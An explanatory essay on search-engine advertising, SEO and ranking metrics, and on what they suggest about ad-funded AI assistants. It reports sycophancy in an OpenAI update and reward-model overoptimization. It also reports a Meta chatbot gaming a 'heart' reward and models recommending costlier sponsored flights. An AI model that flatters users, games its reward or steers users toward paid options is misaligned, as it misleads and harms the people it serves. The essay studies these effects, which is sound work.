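# What the decline of web search quality suggests about AI assistants funded by advertising

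## How search engines and AI assistants are optimized, and what drift means

A web search engine takes a few words from a user, looks them up in an index of web pages and returns a ranked list of links. An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT takes a question in ordinary language and writes an answer. Most people use both for free. Advertisers have paid for web search since about 2000, and in 2026 OpenAI began to show ads in ChatGPT too, so the history of search is the closest thing to a precedent for assistants. Many people complain that search results got worse while search companies grew rich on ads, and if they are right, the precedent is discouraging. Whether they are right, and whether the same could happen to an assistant, depends on how companies tune these products and what they tune them for.

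### The results page and who pays for it

A search results page contains organic results and ads. Organic results are links that the ranking system placed and nobody paid for. Ads are links that a company paid to have shown, usually at a price per click that an auction sets. Ad load is how many ads a user sees per page and how much space they take up. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, advertisers can pay to appear in marked sections, but "no one can buy better placement in the Search results".

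Website owners pay nothing for organic search results, but the visitors those results bring are worth money. Some sites sell products, some show ads, and some carry affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. All of them gain from ranking higher. Search engine optimization, or SEO, means changing web pages so that they rank higher, whether or not they become more useful. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) point out that a high-ranking affiliate site inherits users' trust in the search engine, which gives its owner a reason to work on the site's ranking instead of its reviews. Users pay nothing to search, so they have little leverage except the option of going elsewhere.

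### Why companies steer by proxies

People who use a search engine want the right answer with little effort. The search company can't observe whether they got it and sees only signs, such as a click, a pause, or a second query in different words. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity, such as the number of clicks, used in place of the user benefit, which nobody can measure directly.

It is hard to tell from users' behavior whether a search succeeded. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) asked trained judges to decide which queries had succeeded, based on recordings of whole search sessions. They judged that 53.2% of queries without a click had succeeded, typically because the answer was on the results page, and that 6.5% of queries with a click had failed. The sample overrepresents difficult sessions, so these rates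 don't apply to search as a whole, but they show that a click is not the same as success. An older rule for guessing which queries without a click had succeeded was right 45% of the time, worse than a coin flip, while the new model, which combines scrolling, reading time and rephrased queries, was right 68% of the time. Even the judges were inferring satisfaction from recordings rather than asking users. AI-written answers at the top of the page make success harder to measure, since they give people fewer reasons to click.

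Google relies on paid raters and live experiments. According to *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020), the company takes a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries and shows raters two results pages for each, one from the current system and one from a proposed change. The raters, who numbered more than 10,000 at the time, judge every listed page against more than 160 pages of guidelines. An individual rating does not set a page's position, but ratings in aggregate shape the system. Search Engine Land's *Why information satisfaction is key to Google's ranking algorithms* quotes the transcript of Google's antitrust trial, in which the company's search executive Pandu Nayak agreed that a score called IS, for information satisfaction, was Google's "primary top level measure of quality" and that Google fine-tuned one of its ranking components on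 IS data.

The live experiments are A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Google usually starts with 0.1% of users and measures what they click on, how many queries they make, how often they abandon a query and how long they take to click. In 2023 it ran 16,871 such experiments and launched 4,781 changes, about thirteen a day. Engineers review each proposed change, but at that pace their decisions depend heavily on which metrics they see. Short tests also miss harm that builds slowly, such as a loss of trust. To detect it, a company needs a long-term holdback, a randomly chosen group of users kept for months on an older or ad-free version.

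### How an assistant gets its behaviour

The model inside an AI assistant first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of treating users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model after pretraining. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Many of these scores come from a reward model, a second model trained on human or user judgments, such as which of two answers a person preferred. Once trained, the reward model can score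 any number of answers without a person reading them.

AI assistants are trained with several reward signals at once. OpenAI's include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The developer decides how much each signal counts, and these weights, which users never see, largely determine how the assistant behaves.

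After training, the company can still change the assistant's behaviour by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions to the model that users normally do not see. These edits are easy to make and take effect quickly. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the harm. It began replacing the model itself on Monday, which took about a day.

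Many assistants also retrieve web pages. When a user asks about a recent event or a product, the software runs a search and copies text from some of the results into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from that text. Such an assistant inherits the strengths and weaknesses of the search ranking it uses, and site owners have the same motive to influence it as they have to influence a search engine.

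The last step is deciding which version to release. OpenAI runs a candidate model through sets of test questions, which it describes as a proxy for usefulness, and through safety checks. Experienced staff also talk to the model and form an impression. OpenAI then gives the model to a small share of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns. The flattering update of April 2025 passed this process. It did well on the test questions and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test-question and A/B results, and later called that the wrong decision.

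### Goodhart's law

Proxies work reasonably well as long as people only observe them. Problems start when people optimize for them, as Goodhart's law states: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a search company rewards its engineers for raising the number of queries, because a better search engine attracts more of them. A results page that fails also raises the number, because it makes people search twice.

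Something very like this happened by accident at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in one experiment made Bing return very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now compared well with the organic results. Executives had made share of queries and revenue per search top long-term goals for Bing, so a team that trusted these short-term numbers would have released the faulty version.

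The remedy that Kohavi and colleagues propose starts from splitting the query count into factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of activity that ends with half an hour of inactivity. Sessions per user should go up, on the reasoning that satisfied people come back. Queries per session should go down, provided users finished what they came for. The number of users isn't a useful measure in an experiment, because the design fixes it in advance. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a Cambridge University Press textbook on A/B testing, Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, since a company that considered only revenue could fill its site with ads.

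Sessions per user is a better proxy than queries, but it is still imperfect. Hwang and colleagues compared it with their own measure, based on the judges' verdicts, in twelve experiments where sessions per user had clearly changed. The two measures moved in the same direction in six of the seven experiments that changed ranking or presentation. They agreed in only one of the other five, which covered broader changes to the interface and to how the page makes money. Twelve experiments is a small sample, but it is concerning that agreement was weakest where conflicts between revenue and users are most likely.

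For assistants, the reward model is the proxy, and there is a cleaner experiment on what happens when training pushes against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a known truth to compare the proxy with, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. At first the true score rose. Then it fell, while the score from the proxy went on climbing. In the simplest method, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the best. Here a short formula fits the true score *R*:

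*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far optimization has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant *α* represents the early gains from optimization, and *β* represents the losses that later offset them. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the model is no better than before optimization began. Training the reward model on more data raised true scores and reduced this effect. Optimizing a proxy is therefore often beneficial up to a point, but a company that watches only the proxy cannot tell where that point is. The experiment used a model to provide the true scores, so the exact curve may not hold for real people.

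A similar but messier pattern appears with real people. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart. Only about one message in a thousand got one. The team chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active again in the second week. They then trained three versions of an assistant, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live A/B test, the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety dropped, and helpfulness dropped further as the weight on hearts went up. Under heavy optimization,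 the model also started ending responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly.

### Where an objective can drift

Objective drift is a gradual change in what a product is optimized for in practice, whether or not anyone decided on it or announced it. A company's mission statement can stay the same for decades while its product comes to be optimized for something else. In an assistant, drift can occur at three levels.

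One is the training objective, which is what the model learns to score well on. Raising the weight on hearts from 0 to 0.3 was a change of this kind, and it was unusually visible because Meta published it. Changing the objective alters the model itself, so the effects can appear in any conversation, even one unrelated to the reason for the change.

Operator instructions can drift while the model stays the same. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested, but did not require, favouring airlines that paid the company a commission. Given the choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 models they tested recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Because this kind of drift involves no retraining, a company can reverse it in an afternoon. Its staff can also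 read the instruction, which isn't possible with a reward that has already shaped a model.

The launch metrics are the easiest level to overlook. Suppose a company keeps revenue out of its assistant's rewards and system prompt, but its candidate models differ slightly, by chance, in how often they end an answer by suggesting a purchase. If the company always ships the candidate that earns the most and starts the next round from it, the assistant will come to suggest purchases more often, although nobody asked for that. Search engines have long been selected in this way. Revenue is one part of Bing's launch criterion, and giving it slightly more weight would be drift even if no engineer intended to make the ranking worse.

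Drift and decline can each occur without the other. A search company that tries as hard as ever to serve its users may still return worse results because the web has deteriorated or spammers have become more skilled. Bevendorff and colleagues followed product-review searches for a year and found that ranking updates, especially Google's, did help, but only temporarily. An assistant can also drift while its users notice nothing, or even grow fonder of it, as the hearts at Meta suggest. If better models raise the quality of answers every few months, a company could give up part of each gain for revenue and still offer a product that improves every year. User complaints and user satisfaction are therefore both weak evidence of whether an assistant has drifted. Reward weights, system prompts and launch criteria are stronger evidence, but companies keep most of that private.

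## 1998 to 2020: search ads, their separation from results, and rising ad load

### The 1998 warning

Before they founded Google, Brin and Page (1998) predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers." The prediction appears in "Advertising and Mixed Motives", an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which describes a prototype they built as doctoral students at Stanford University. The prototype ranked pages with the help of PageRank, a score that depends on how many other pages link to a page and how important those pages are.

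Brin and Page worried first that advertising would bias the ranking of results. When someone typed "cellular phone" into their Google prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those advertisers. Subtle bias worried them more than crude favouritism, which people tend to notice. OpenText, which reportedly sold the top positions for particular queries, caused an uproar and was soon no longer a viable search engine. But if a search engine added a small bonus to the scores of friendly companies and subtracted a little from their competitors' scores, users would have almost no way of finding out.

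Advertising could also weaken a search engine's reasons to improve, even if nobody tampered with the ranking. Brin and Page found that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when they searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that query. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the revenue from it. They thought that, in general, the better the results, the fewer ads people need to find what they want, but they allowed that companies would always pay to win customers from each other or to announce something genuinely new. To address the problem, they called for a competitive search engine that was transparent and stayed in the academic world. Google became a company later the same year and began selling ads in 2000.

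### Paid placement and the first disclosure rules

GoTo.com, which opened in 1998 and renamed itself Overture in 2001, sold places in its search rankings. Advertisers bid a price per click for a search term, and the highest bidder's link came first. GoTo showed the price next to each link on its own site, so users could see how much each advertiser was paying. It also supplied paid listings to larger search engines and portals, many of which were less open about the payments.

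In July 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained about seven search companies, not including Google, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. The group's director, Gary Ruskin, told Information Today that the companies had "chosen crass commercialism over editorial integrity".

The FTC (2002) answered with a staff letter that shaped the debate for the next decade. The letter distinguishes paid placement from paid inclusion. In paid placement, a site pays for a higher position than relevance alone would give it. In paid inclusion, a site pays to be indexed at all, or to be indexed sooner, which need not affect its rank. The staff reasoned that search engines had always ranked by relevance, so people would assume they still did, and unmarked paid placement could deceive them.

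Eleven of the seven companies' twelve search sites already separated paid results from the rest, but the labeling was a problem. Some sites used "Sponsored Links", which FTC staff thought was a step in the right direction. Others used "Products and Services", "Resources" or "Spotlight", or no label at all. The FTC took no formal action but wrote to search companies asking them to make their disclosures clear and conspicuous.

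The letter also cites a Consumers Union survey in which 60% of US internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently, and a survey for the BBC in which 71% of British users did not know about the practice. Once the US respondents knew, 80% said that disclosure was important. But 56% said that clear disclosure of such payments would make no difference to whether they used a search engine, and only 30% said it would make them less likely to use it.

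### The auction that Google built

Google's self-service ad system, AdWords, opened in October 2000 and at first charged advertisers for each thousand times an ad appeared. In 2002 Google moved to charging per click, as GoTo did, but it ranked ads by the bid multiplied by the rate at which users clicked on the ad, while GoTo ranked them by bid alone.

Suppose two companies want to advertise on the same query. The first bids $2.00 a click for Ad A, and 5% of the people who see the ad click on it. The second bids $3.00 for Ad B, but only 2% click.

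score of A = $2.00 × 0.05 = $0.10

score of B = $3.00 × 0.02 = $0.06

The score is what the search engine could expect to earn each time it shows the ad if the advertiser paid its full bid. A ranks first although it bids less. Google adopted a generalized second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest price that keeps it ahead of the next ad instead of its full bid. For A, that is $0.06 / 0.05 = $1.20 a click.

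In a thousand searches, A gets 50 clicks in the top position and pays $60. If the search engine ranked by bid alone and charged the winner the runner-up's bid, B would be on top, and its 20 clicks at $2.00 each would bring in $40. So the search engine earns more by giving the best position to the ad that more people click. Advertisers also have a reason to write ads that more people click. If A rewrites its ad and its click rate rises to 6%, its price per click falls to $1.00.

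This is the best answer to the 1998 warning because it ties revenue to relevance, though only partly. Click rates reflect interest, but they also rise when an ad promises more than it delivers or when people don't realize it is an ad. The auction also compares ads only with each other, so the winning ad can still be less useful than the organic result it pushes down.

Search engines deal with this second problem through a threshold. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages*, explain that search engines usually cap the number of ads in each part of the page and place an ad above the organic results only if its score exceeds a set value. Ads that miss this threshold go to a less visible spot. The search engine can therefore change its ad load by changing the threshold, without altering the organic ranking or the page design.

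The airline's problem from 1998 also persisted. Sahni and Zhang mention later research on searches for a particular brand, which found that companies advertise defensively on their own names. Even if the organic results list a company first, a competitor can buy the space above them, so the company pays for visitors who were already looking for it.

### More ads above the results, with quieter labels

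In its first years, Google ran AdWords ads in a column to the right of the results and shaded the ads above them. In *For What It's Worth*, Battelle (January 2007) went back to the 1998 appendix partly because of what he called "the increasing creep in the number of ads we all see". He gave no counts, and a consistent public count for the whole period is hard to find, but the changes in layout and labelling are easier to date.

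| When | What changed on Google's results page |
|---|---|
| 2000s | Ads above the results sit on a coloured background under the words "Sponsored Links" |
| November 2010 | "Ads" replaces "Sponsored Links" |
| Late 2013 to early 2014 | Google removes the coloured background and puts a small yellow "Ad" tag beside each ad |
| February 2016 | Text ads disappear from the right-hand column on computers; up to four, instead of three, can appear above the results |
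| June 2016 | The tag turns green, like the web address next to it |
| Early 2017 | The tag becomes a green outline on white |
| May 2019 (phones) and January 2020 (computers) | A black "Ad" takes the place where organic results show the site's icon |
| October 2022 | "Sponsored" replaces "Ad", first on phones |
| October 2025 | One "Sponsored results" heading covers a group of text ads, with a button to hide them |

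Counting ads can mislead, as a change Google made in February 2016 shows. It cut the maximum number of text ads on a page from eleven to seven by removing those in the right-hand column, which earned little, but it also added a lucrative fourth ad above the results. Hardly anyone clicks on ads in the right-hand column. In Sahni and Zhang's data, from a search engine that still had one in 2017, more than 90% of ad clicks went to ads above the results in the main column, and the first ad on the right got roughly a tenth as many clicks as the lowest of those. Google reserved the fourth ad for what it called highly commercial queries, where an extra ad is worth most, so the first organic result starts furthest down the page on those queries.

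Google removed the shading from its search ads within a year of the FTC advising search engines to make ads easier to distinguish. On June 24, 2013, the FTC sent updated guidance to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and to 17 high-traffic ones specializing in shopping, travel and local business. Its staff wrote that paid results had become harder to distinguish from other results in recent years. The guidance recommended a text label, along with more prominent shading with a clear outline, a distinct border, or both. In the cover letter to the specialized companies, Engle (2013), who ran the agency's advertising division, asked each to review its pages and make any necessary changes.

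The FTC's guidance cited an online survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognize the top ads as different from the other results and said that the shading behind them was white. A bright yellow tag on every ad may therefore have been an improvement over the shading. The later changes are harder to see as improvements, because the tag lost first its contrasting colour, then its solid fill, and finally its separate place on the page. In January 2020 the black "Ad" appeared where an organic result had its icon, and users complained that they could no longer tell the two apart. Within two weeks Google said that it would try other designs, and it began testing pages without the icons.

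The FTC never brought a case against Google or Bing based on its guidance. Before the agency updated that guidance, a journalist who had covered search since 1996 asked it to check whether anyone was complying with the 2002 letter. In Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, he wrote that the FTC seemed to be failing to enforce its guidance.

Experiments suggest that the wording of ad labels affects how people click. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, showed a random group of users search pages that labeled ads "Paid Advertisements" instead of the usual "Sponsored links" or "Ads". Those users clicked on about a quarter fewer ads. Some had presumably been clicking on ads without recognizing them, though the blunter phrase may simply have put people off.

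By contrast, Nair and Sahni (2016) found in an experiment on a restaurant search service that ads in the same format as ordinary listings attracted more business when users could clearly identify them as ads. Someone choosing a restaurant may take a paid listing as a sign that the owner is confident, and the ads and ordinary listings are all for restaurants. I don't expect this result to carry over to web search, where an ad for a loan company can appear above an article comparing loan companies.

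If less noticeable labels bring in slightly more ad clicks, Google could have produced the sequence in the table by repeatedly launching whichever design did better on its metrics, without anyone deciding to confuse users. The table doesn't show whether this happened, and finding out would require evidence from Google's internal tests.

The most recent changes partly reverse the trend. The 2025 heading stays visible as the user scrolls, and Google says the button for hiding ads builds long-term trust. But according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Different Auctions Locations May Impact CTR & Impression Rates* (2025), Google has also experimented with showing the same ad in more than one place on a page, because each place has its own auction.

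### How Google measured ads blindness

Google's own ads team found that showing more ads does not always make more money in the long run, which gives a search company a reason to limit them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied ads blindness, in which users learn to ignore ads. They call the opposite effect sightedness, in which users who have seen good ads become more willing to click on them.

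An ordinary A/B test is bad at detecting this learning. Suppose one group of users sees the usual page for three months while another sees a page with more ads. The second group clicks on more ads from the first day because there are more of them, so learning appears only as a slow change in the gap between the groups. But the gap also changes with the seasons and with other updates to the system, often by more than the effect of learning. The team tried to correct for this with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

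They solved the problem by giving everyone version A after the three months and then comparing the groups. If the group that used to see more ads now clicks on fewer of them than the other group does, the difference must come from what the users experienced earlier, because both groups now see the same page. The researchers also compare the groups on version A before the experiment starts, to check that the random assignment worked.

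This method, which they call a post-period, measures users' learning only after the experiment ends. To measure it during the experiment, they added a second group. Google identifies users in these experiments by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. It shows version B to one fixed set of users every day. Each day it also draws a new random set from a large pool of users who almost always see version A, and shows them version B for that day only. On day 60, both sets see the same page, but the first has seen it for two months and the second is new to it. The difference in how often the two sets click on ads measures what the first set has learned so far.

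The researchers tracked ten changes to ad load and ranking this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, along a curve of roughly this form:

*L*(*t*) = *L*∞ (1 − e^(−*kt*))

*L*(*t*) is the change in willingness to click after time *t*, *L*∞ is the change users eventually settle at, and *k* is the speed of learning. One value of *k* fitted all ten changes reasonably well. The size and direction of the change depended on the ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper behind the researchers' account, reports that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on drove their learning. The researchers measured ad quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to.

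A simple example shows why this matters for revenue. Suppose a new design shows more ads and raises revenue by 3% at once, but users gradually learn to click on ads 5% less. In the end, revenue is

1.03 × 0.95 = 0.979

of what it was, a loss of about 2%. A short test would have recommended the design. If *k* were one eighth per week, to take an invented value, revenue would still be up by almost 2% after a two-week test. The gain would disappear only in the seventh week.

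Google acted on these results. In 2011 it changed its ad-ranking formula to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. On phones, where the learning was especially strong, it cut the ad load by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, but they don't give revenue figures.

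Internal slides that became an exhibit in Google's antitrust trial show how the idea works in the auction. Google (2023) gives an ad's long-term value as

long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − *β*

where *β* is the "blindness" cost, the estimated future revenue that Google loses when showing the ad makes people less willing to click. If ad B from the earlier example, with its score of $0.06, had a blindness cost of $0.07, its long-term value would be negative, and Google would do better to leave the space empty. The slides also describe a set of changes called Melting Pot, which cut ad load dramatically by raising the minimum that ads had to reach. Revenue per search fell sharply, then recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. The latest results at the time also suggested that users were searching about 0.4% more. The same minimums raise the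 prices that advertisers pay, which is one reason why they came up at the trial.

The method has been influential. Cai, Liaw and Velegkas (2024), in *User Response in Ad Auctions*, work out the auction that earns the most over time when the ads a user sees today change how likely that user is to click tomorrow. But Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* that the measurement has a weakness in personalized systems. After two months of version B, the users have changed, but so have the system's data about them and therefore what it shows them. If we compare these users with the fresh daily group, we attribute all of the difference to changes in the users.

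A more basic limit of this research is that Google chose the ad load that maximized its own long-term revenue, which protects users only from harms that eventually make them click less. People can learn to avoid bad ads only if they know which results are ads. If a less noticeable label causes them to blame a poor page on the search results in general, their clicks on ads may hardly change. Hohnhold and colleagues say that their models leave out changes to the interface because those proved much harder to understand. The best evidence that revenue and user satisfaction go together therefore covers the number and quality of ads, but not their labels. The findings also left room for ad load to rise, and Google added the fourth top ad in 2016, a year after they were published.

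### Whether users dislike search ads

All of this assumes that ads are a drawback that users accept in exchange for a free service. Survey results are mixed. In one survey that Sahni and Zhang cite, 76% of US adults called search ads annoying and 33% called them helpful. Sahni and Zhang ran an experiment that looked at what people did, and it is the strongest evidence that search ads can make users better off.

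In 2017, an unnamed but widely used US search engine randomly divided about 3.3 million users into two groups for two months. One group saw the usual pages. For the other, the search engine raised the score an ad needed to appear in the main column, which moved some ads to the side of the page and let organic results move up. According to *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Kinni, 2024), 17% of the ads that would have been in the main column lost their place. The ranking of the organic results was the same for both groups.

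Users who saw the normal number of ads made 2.47% more searches than users who saw fewer, and came back for more sessions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people disliked ads. The users who saw the normal number also clicked on 4.2% more ads and 0.78% fewer organic results, and the search engine earned between 4.3% and 14.6% more from them.

One objection is that people also search more when the results are bad, as happened with the bug at Bing, but Sahni and Zhang have two good replies. First, the difference between the groups continued after the experiment ended, when both saw the same pages again and extra ads could no longer be hindering anyone. Second, the difference was larger among people who had previously used the search engine to look for a competing one. These people could switch most easily, so they should have been the first to leave if the ads were making the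 service worse.

They attribute this to ads supplying information that the ranking misses. A new website has few links pointing to it and little history of clicks, so it ranks low even if it is exactly what the user wants. Its owner knows that it is good and can pay to be seen. In the data, more than 30% of the sites that advertised never appeared among the organic results, and the newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. The effect on usage was also larger in states where more local businesses had recently set up websites. In 1998, Brin and Page allowed for an exception for advertisers with something genuinely new, and such advertisers seem to be more common than they expected.

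The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The number of searches varied widely between people, with an average of 7.3 over the two months and a standard deviation of 172. A rough calculation from those figures gives a sampling error of about 2.6% for a simple comparison of averages, which is as large as the effect itself. The evidence for an effect therefore comes more from the supporting results, such as the shift across the whole distribution of users and the response of likely switchers. The experiment also left out many frequent users because an error in the search engine's code kept them from being randomly assigned.

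It also tested a small change from a fairly low starting point. On users' first searches, the normal page had an average of one ad in the main column, and 61% of pages had none. Evidence that a second or third ad helps doesn't show that a fourth would help on a page where the organic results are already out of view. Sahni himself says, "We are not saying that all search ads are good". The Melting Pot result, in which a much larger cut in ads at Google coincided with slightly more searching, is compatible with his findings if the first few ads on a page are useful and the weakest ones are not.

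A company may find search ads worth having even if they make users worse off. In *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search*, Moshary studied an online shopping platform that blocked all search ads for 3% of its visitors. The ads took sales away from organic listings and reduced total purchases on the platform. They were still profitable because advertisers paid more than the platform lost in commissions. Shoppers were finding less that they wanted to buy, and the platform could measure this precisely, but it had a good financial reason to keep the ads.

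## 2003 to 2026: search engine optimization, ranking updates, and whether results got worse

Ads account for only some of the complaints about search. Many people are unhappy with the organic results, the unpaid listings that any site owner can try to influence. Confino (2024), in *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*, cites an estimate that search engine optimization (SEO), the industry that helps site owners do this, was a $76 billion business in 2023.

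### How a ranking signal wears out

Google's early ranking relied on links because people who linked to a page were usually recommending it and had nothing to gain from its rank. Once a high rank was worth money, site owners began to buy links, trade them, and set up networks of sites to produce them.

An invented example shows what this does to the signal. Suppose 100 pages cover a topic and 20 of them are good. Sixteen of the good pages have many links, and so do four of the poor ones. If a search engine picks a page with many links, the chance that the page is good is

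16 / (16 + 4) = 80%

Then the owners of 20 more poor pages buy links. The good pages are as good as before, but the chance falls to

16 / (16 + 24) = 40%

The owners of the four good pages with few links now have a reason to buy links too. This is an adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Training in the reward-model experiments led a model to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed proxy, whereas thousands of businesses deliberately look for weaknesses in search rankings and start again whenever the ranking changes.

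Google's first widely noticed crackdown came in November 2003, when an update that site owners nicknamed Florida pushed many commercial pages down the rankings. In 2005 Google and its main rivals introduced "nofollow", a tag that tells search engines not to treat a link as a recommendation. The tag removed the ranking benefit of posting links in blog comments, but it didn't affect links that site owners were paid to leave untagged.

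Thorough pages are usually long, so length goes along with quality until people start padding. In the product-review results that Bevendorff and colleagues collected, higher-ranked pages had more text on average, but the text was simpler and more repetitive. Some of the pages the researchers examined were lists of products with a little filler under each. The correlation doesn't show that Google rewards length itself, but site owners who see long pages at the top may write longer ones either way.

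SEO can also help users. Google (2012) distinguishes "white hat" work, such as using the words that ordinary people search for, from "black hat" tricks that rank a page higher than it deserves. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use SEO in some form. They also cite a study of medical websites in which users thought the more heavily optimized pages showed less expertise.

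### Fifteen years of countermeasures

Google changes its ranking constantly and announces only the larger updates. For the early ones, it usually gave the share of queries whose results had changed enough for a user to notice.

| When | Update or policy | Main target | Effect, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Panda, US only | Copied or shallow pages | 11.8% of queries |
| August 2011 | Panda in most other languages | The same | Typically 6–9% of queries |
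| January 2012 | Page layout | Pages with little visible content above a mass of ads | Under 1% of searches |
| April 2012 | Penguin | Link schemes and keyword stuffing | 3.1% of English queries |
| May 2013 | Penguin 2.0 | The same | 2.3% of US English queries |
| August 2022 to September 2023 | Three helpful content and three product review updates | Pages written for search engines, and thin reviews | – |
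| March 2024 | Core update and three new spam policies | Unoriginal, mass-produced or misplaced content | 45% less low-quality content |
| September 2026 | Fourth spam update of the year | Sites that break the spam policies | No figure |

Panda went after content farms, companies that turned out cheap articles on whatever people were searching for. eWeek's *Google Panda Search Upgrade Goes International* names Demand Media's eHow as an ideal target, although the site also had solid articles. Google had an unusually good check on the update because a week earlier it had released a browser extension that let people block sites they disliked, and it did not use that data in Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reports that Panda nevertheless affected 84% of the several dozen sites that users blocked most. People who install such an extension aren't typical users,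 but data that played no part in tuning the ranking is a much more reliable check than data that did. The later rollout to other languages was milder, affecting 6–9% of queries according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

Penguin targeted manipulative links and wording. One site Google gave as an example had "spun" its text, swapping words until the result was unreadable, and filled it with links to unrelated pages. The update changed results for 5% of queries in Polish, where spam was heavier than in English. A year later, Cutts (2013), in *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today*, counted the new version as the fourth Penguin release. Google would not disclose the signals behind Penguin because spammers could have used them. That is a sensible reason, but the secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking what a ranking change was for.

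The percentages in the table measure how many results moved, not how many improved. Even these figures have become scarce. When Search Engine Roundtable (2025) asked what share of queries the August 2025 spam update had affected, Google declined to answer.

The March 2024 figure is more ambitious because it describes quality. Google first predicted a 40% cut in "low-quality, unoriginal content" in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), then raised the figure to 45% after the rollout. The figure comes from Google's own evaluations and covers work going back to 2022, so it isn't the effect of a single update. The announcement doesn't give the method, and outsiders can't reproduce the result.

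That spring Google also banned two practices. One is buying an expired web address to benefit from its old reputation in search rankings, for example by turning a former medical site into a casino site. The other is producing pages in bulk to attract search traffic. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that an earlier rule had covered automatically generated text, but it had become hard to tell whether a person or a machine had written a page. The new rule applies in either case.

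Measures against spam can give spammers new opportunities. Between May and November 2023, Google raised the ranking of posts by ordinary people, a change it called "hidden gems". Lily Ray, an SEO specialist, told Confino that spammers responded by putting their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and even Google Docs. She called the results the worst she had seen in her 14-year career, but said that Google generally gets things right eventually.

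The contest continues. Rijo (2026), in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*, counts four spam updates in 2026. There had been eleven in the previous four and a half years. The faster pace could mean more spam or quicker enforcement, and Google has not said which. The last update ran from September 24 to October 8, while the other three took about three days or less. A broader core update followed in November and finished on November 24 after almost two weeks, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete*.

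### Trusted sites that rent out their reputation

The third policy of March 2024 has caused the most conflict, because it affects well-known publishers. Pages on a newspaper or university website rank well partly because the site as a whole is strong. Some owners let other companies publish pages there, such as coupons or payday loan reviews, which rank higher than they would on a separate website. Google calls this practice, known in the trade as parasite SEO, site reputation abuse, and began enforcing its rule against it in May 2024.

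At first the rule covered only pages that the host published with little oversight and that existed mainly to rank, but Google tightened it in November. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that moving the offending pages to another part of the same site doesn't solve the problem and may count as an attempt to get around the rule. When Google's reviewers find a violation, they can demote that section of the site by hand, a penalty Google calls a manual action.

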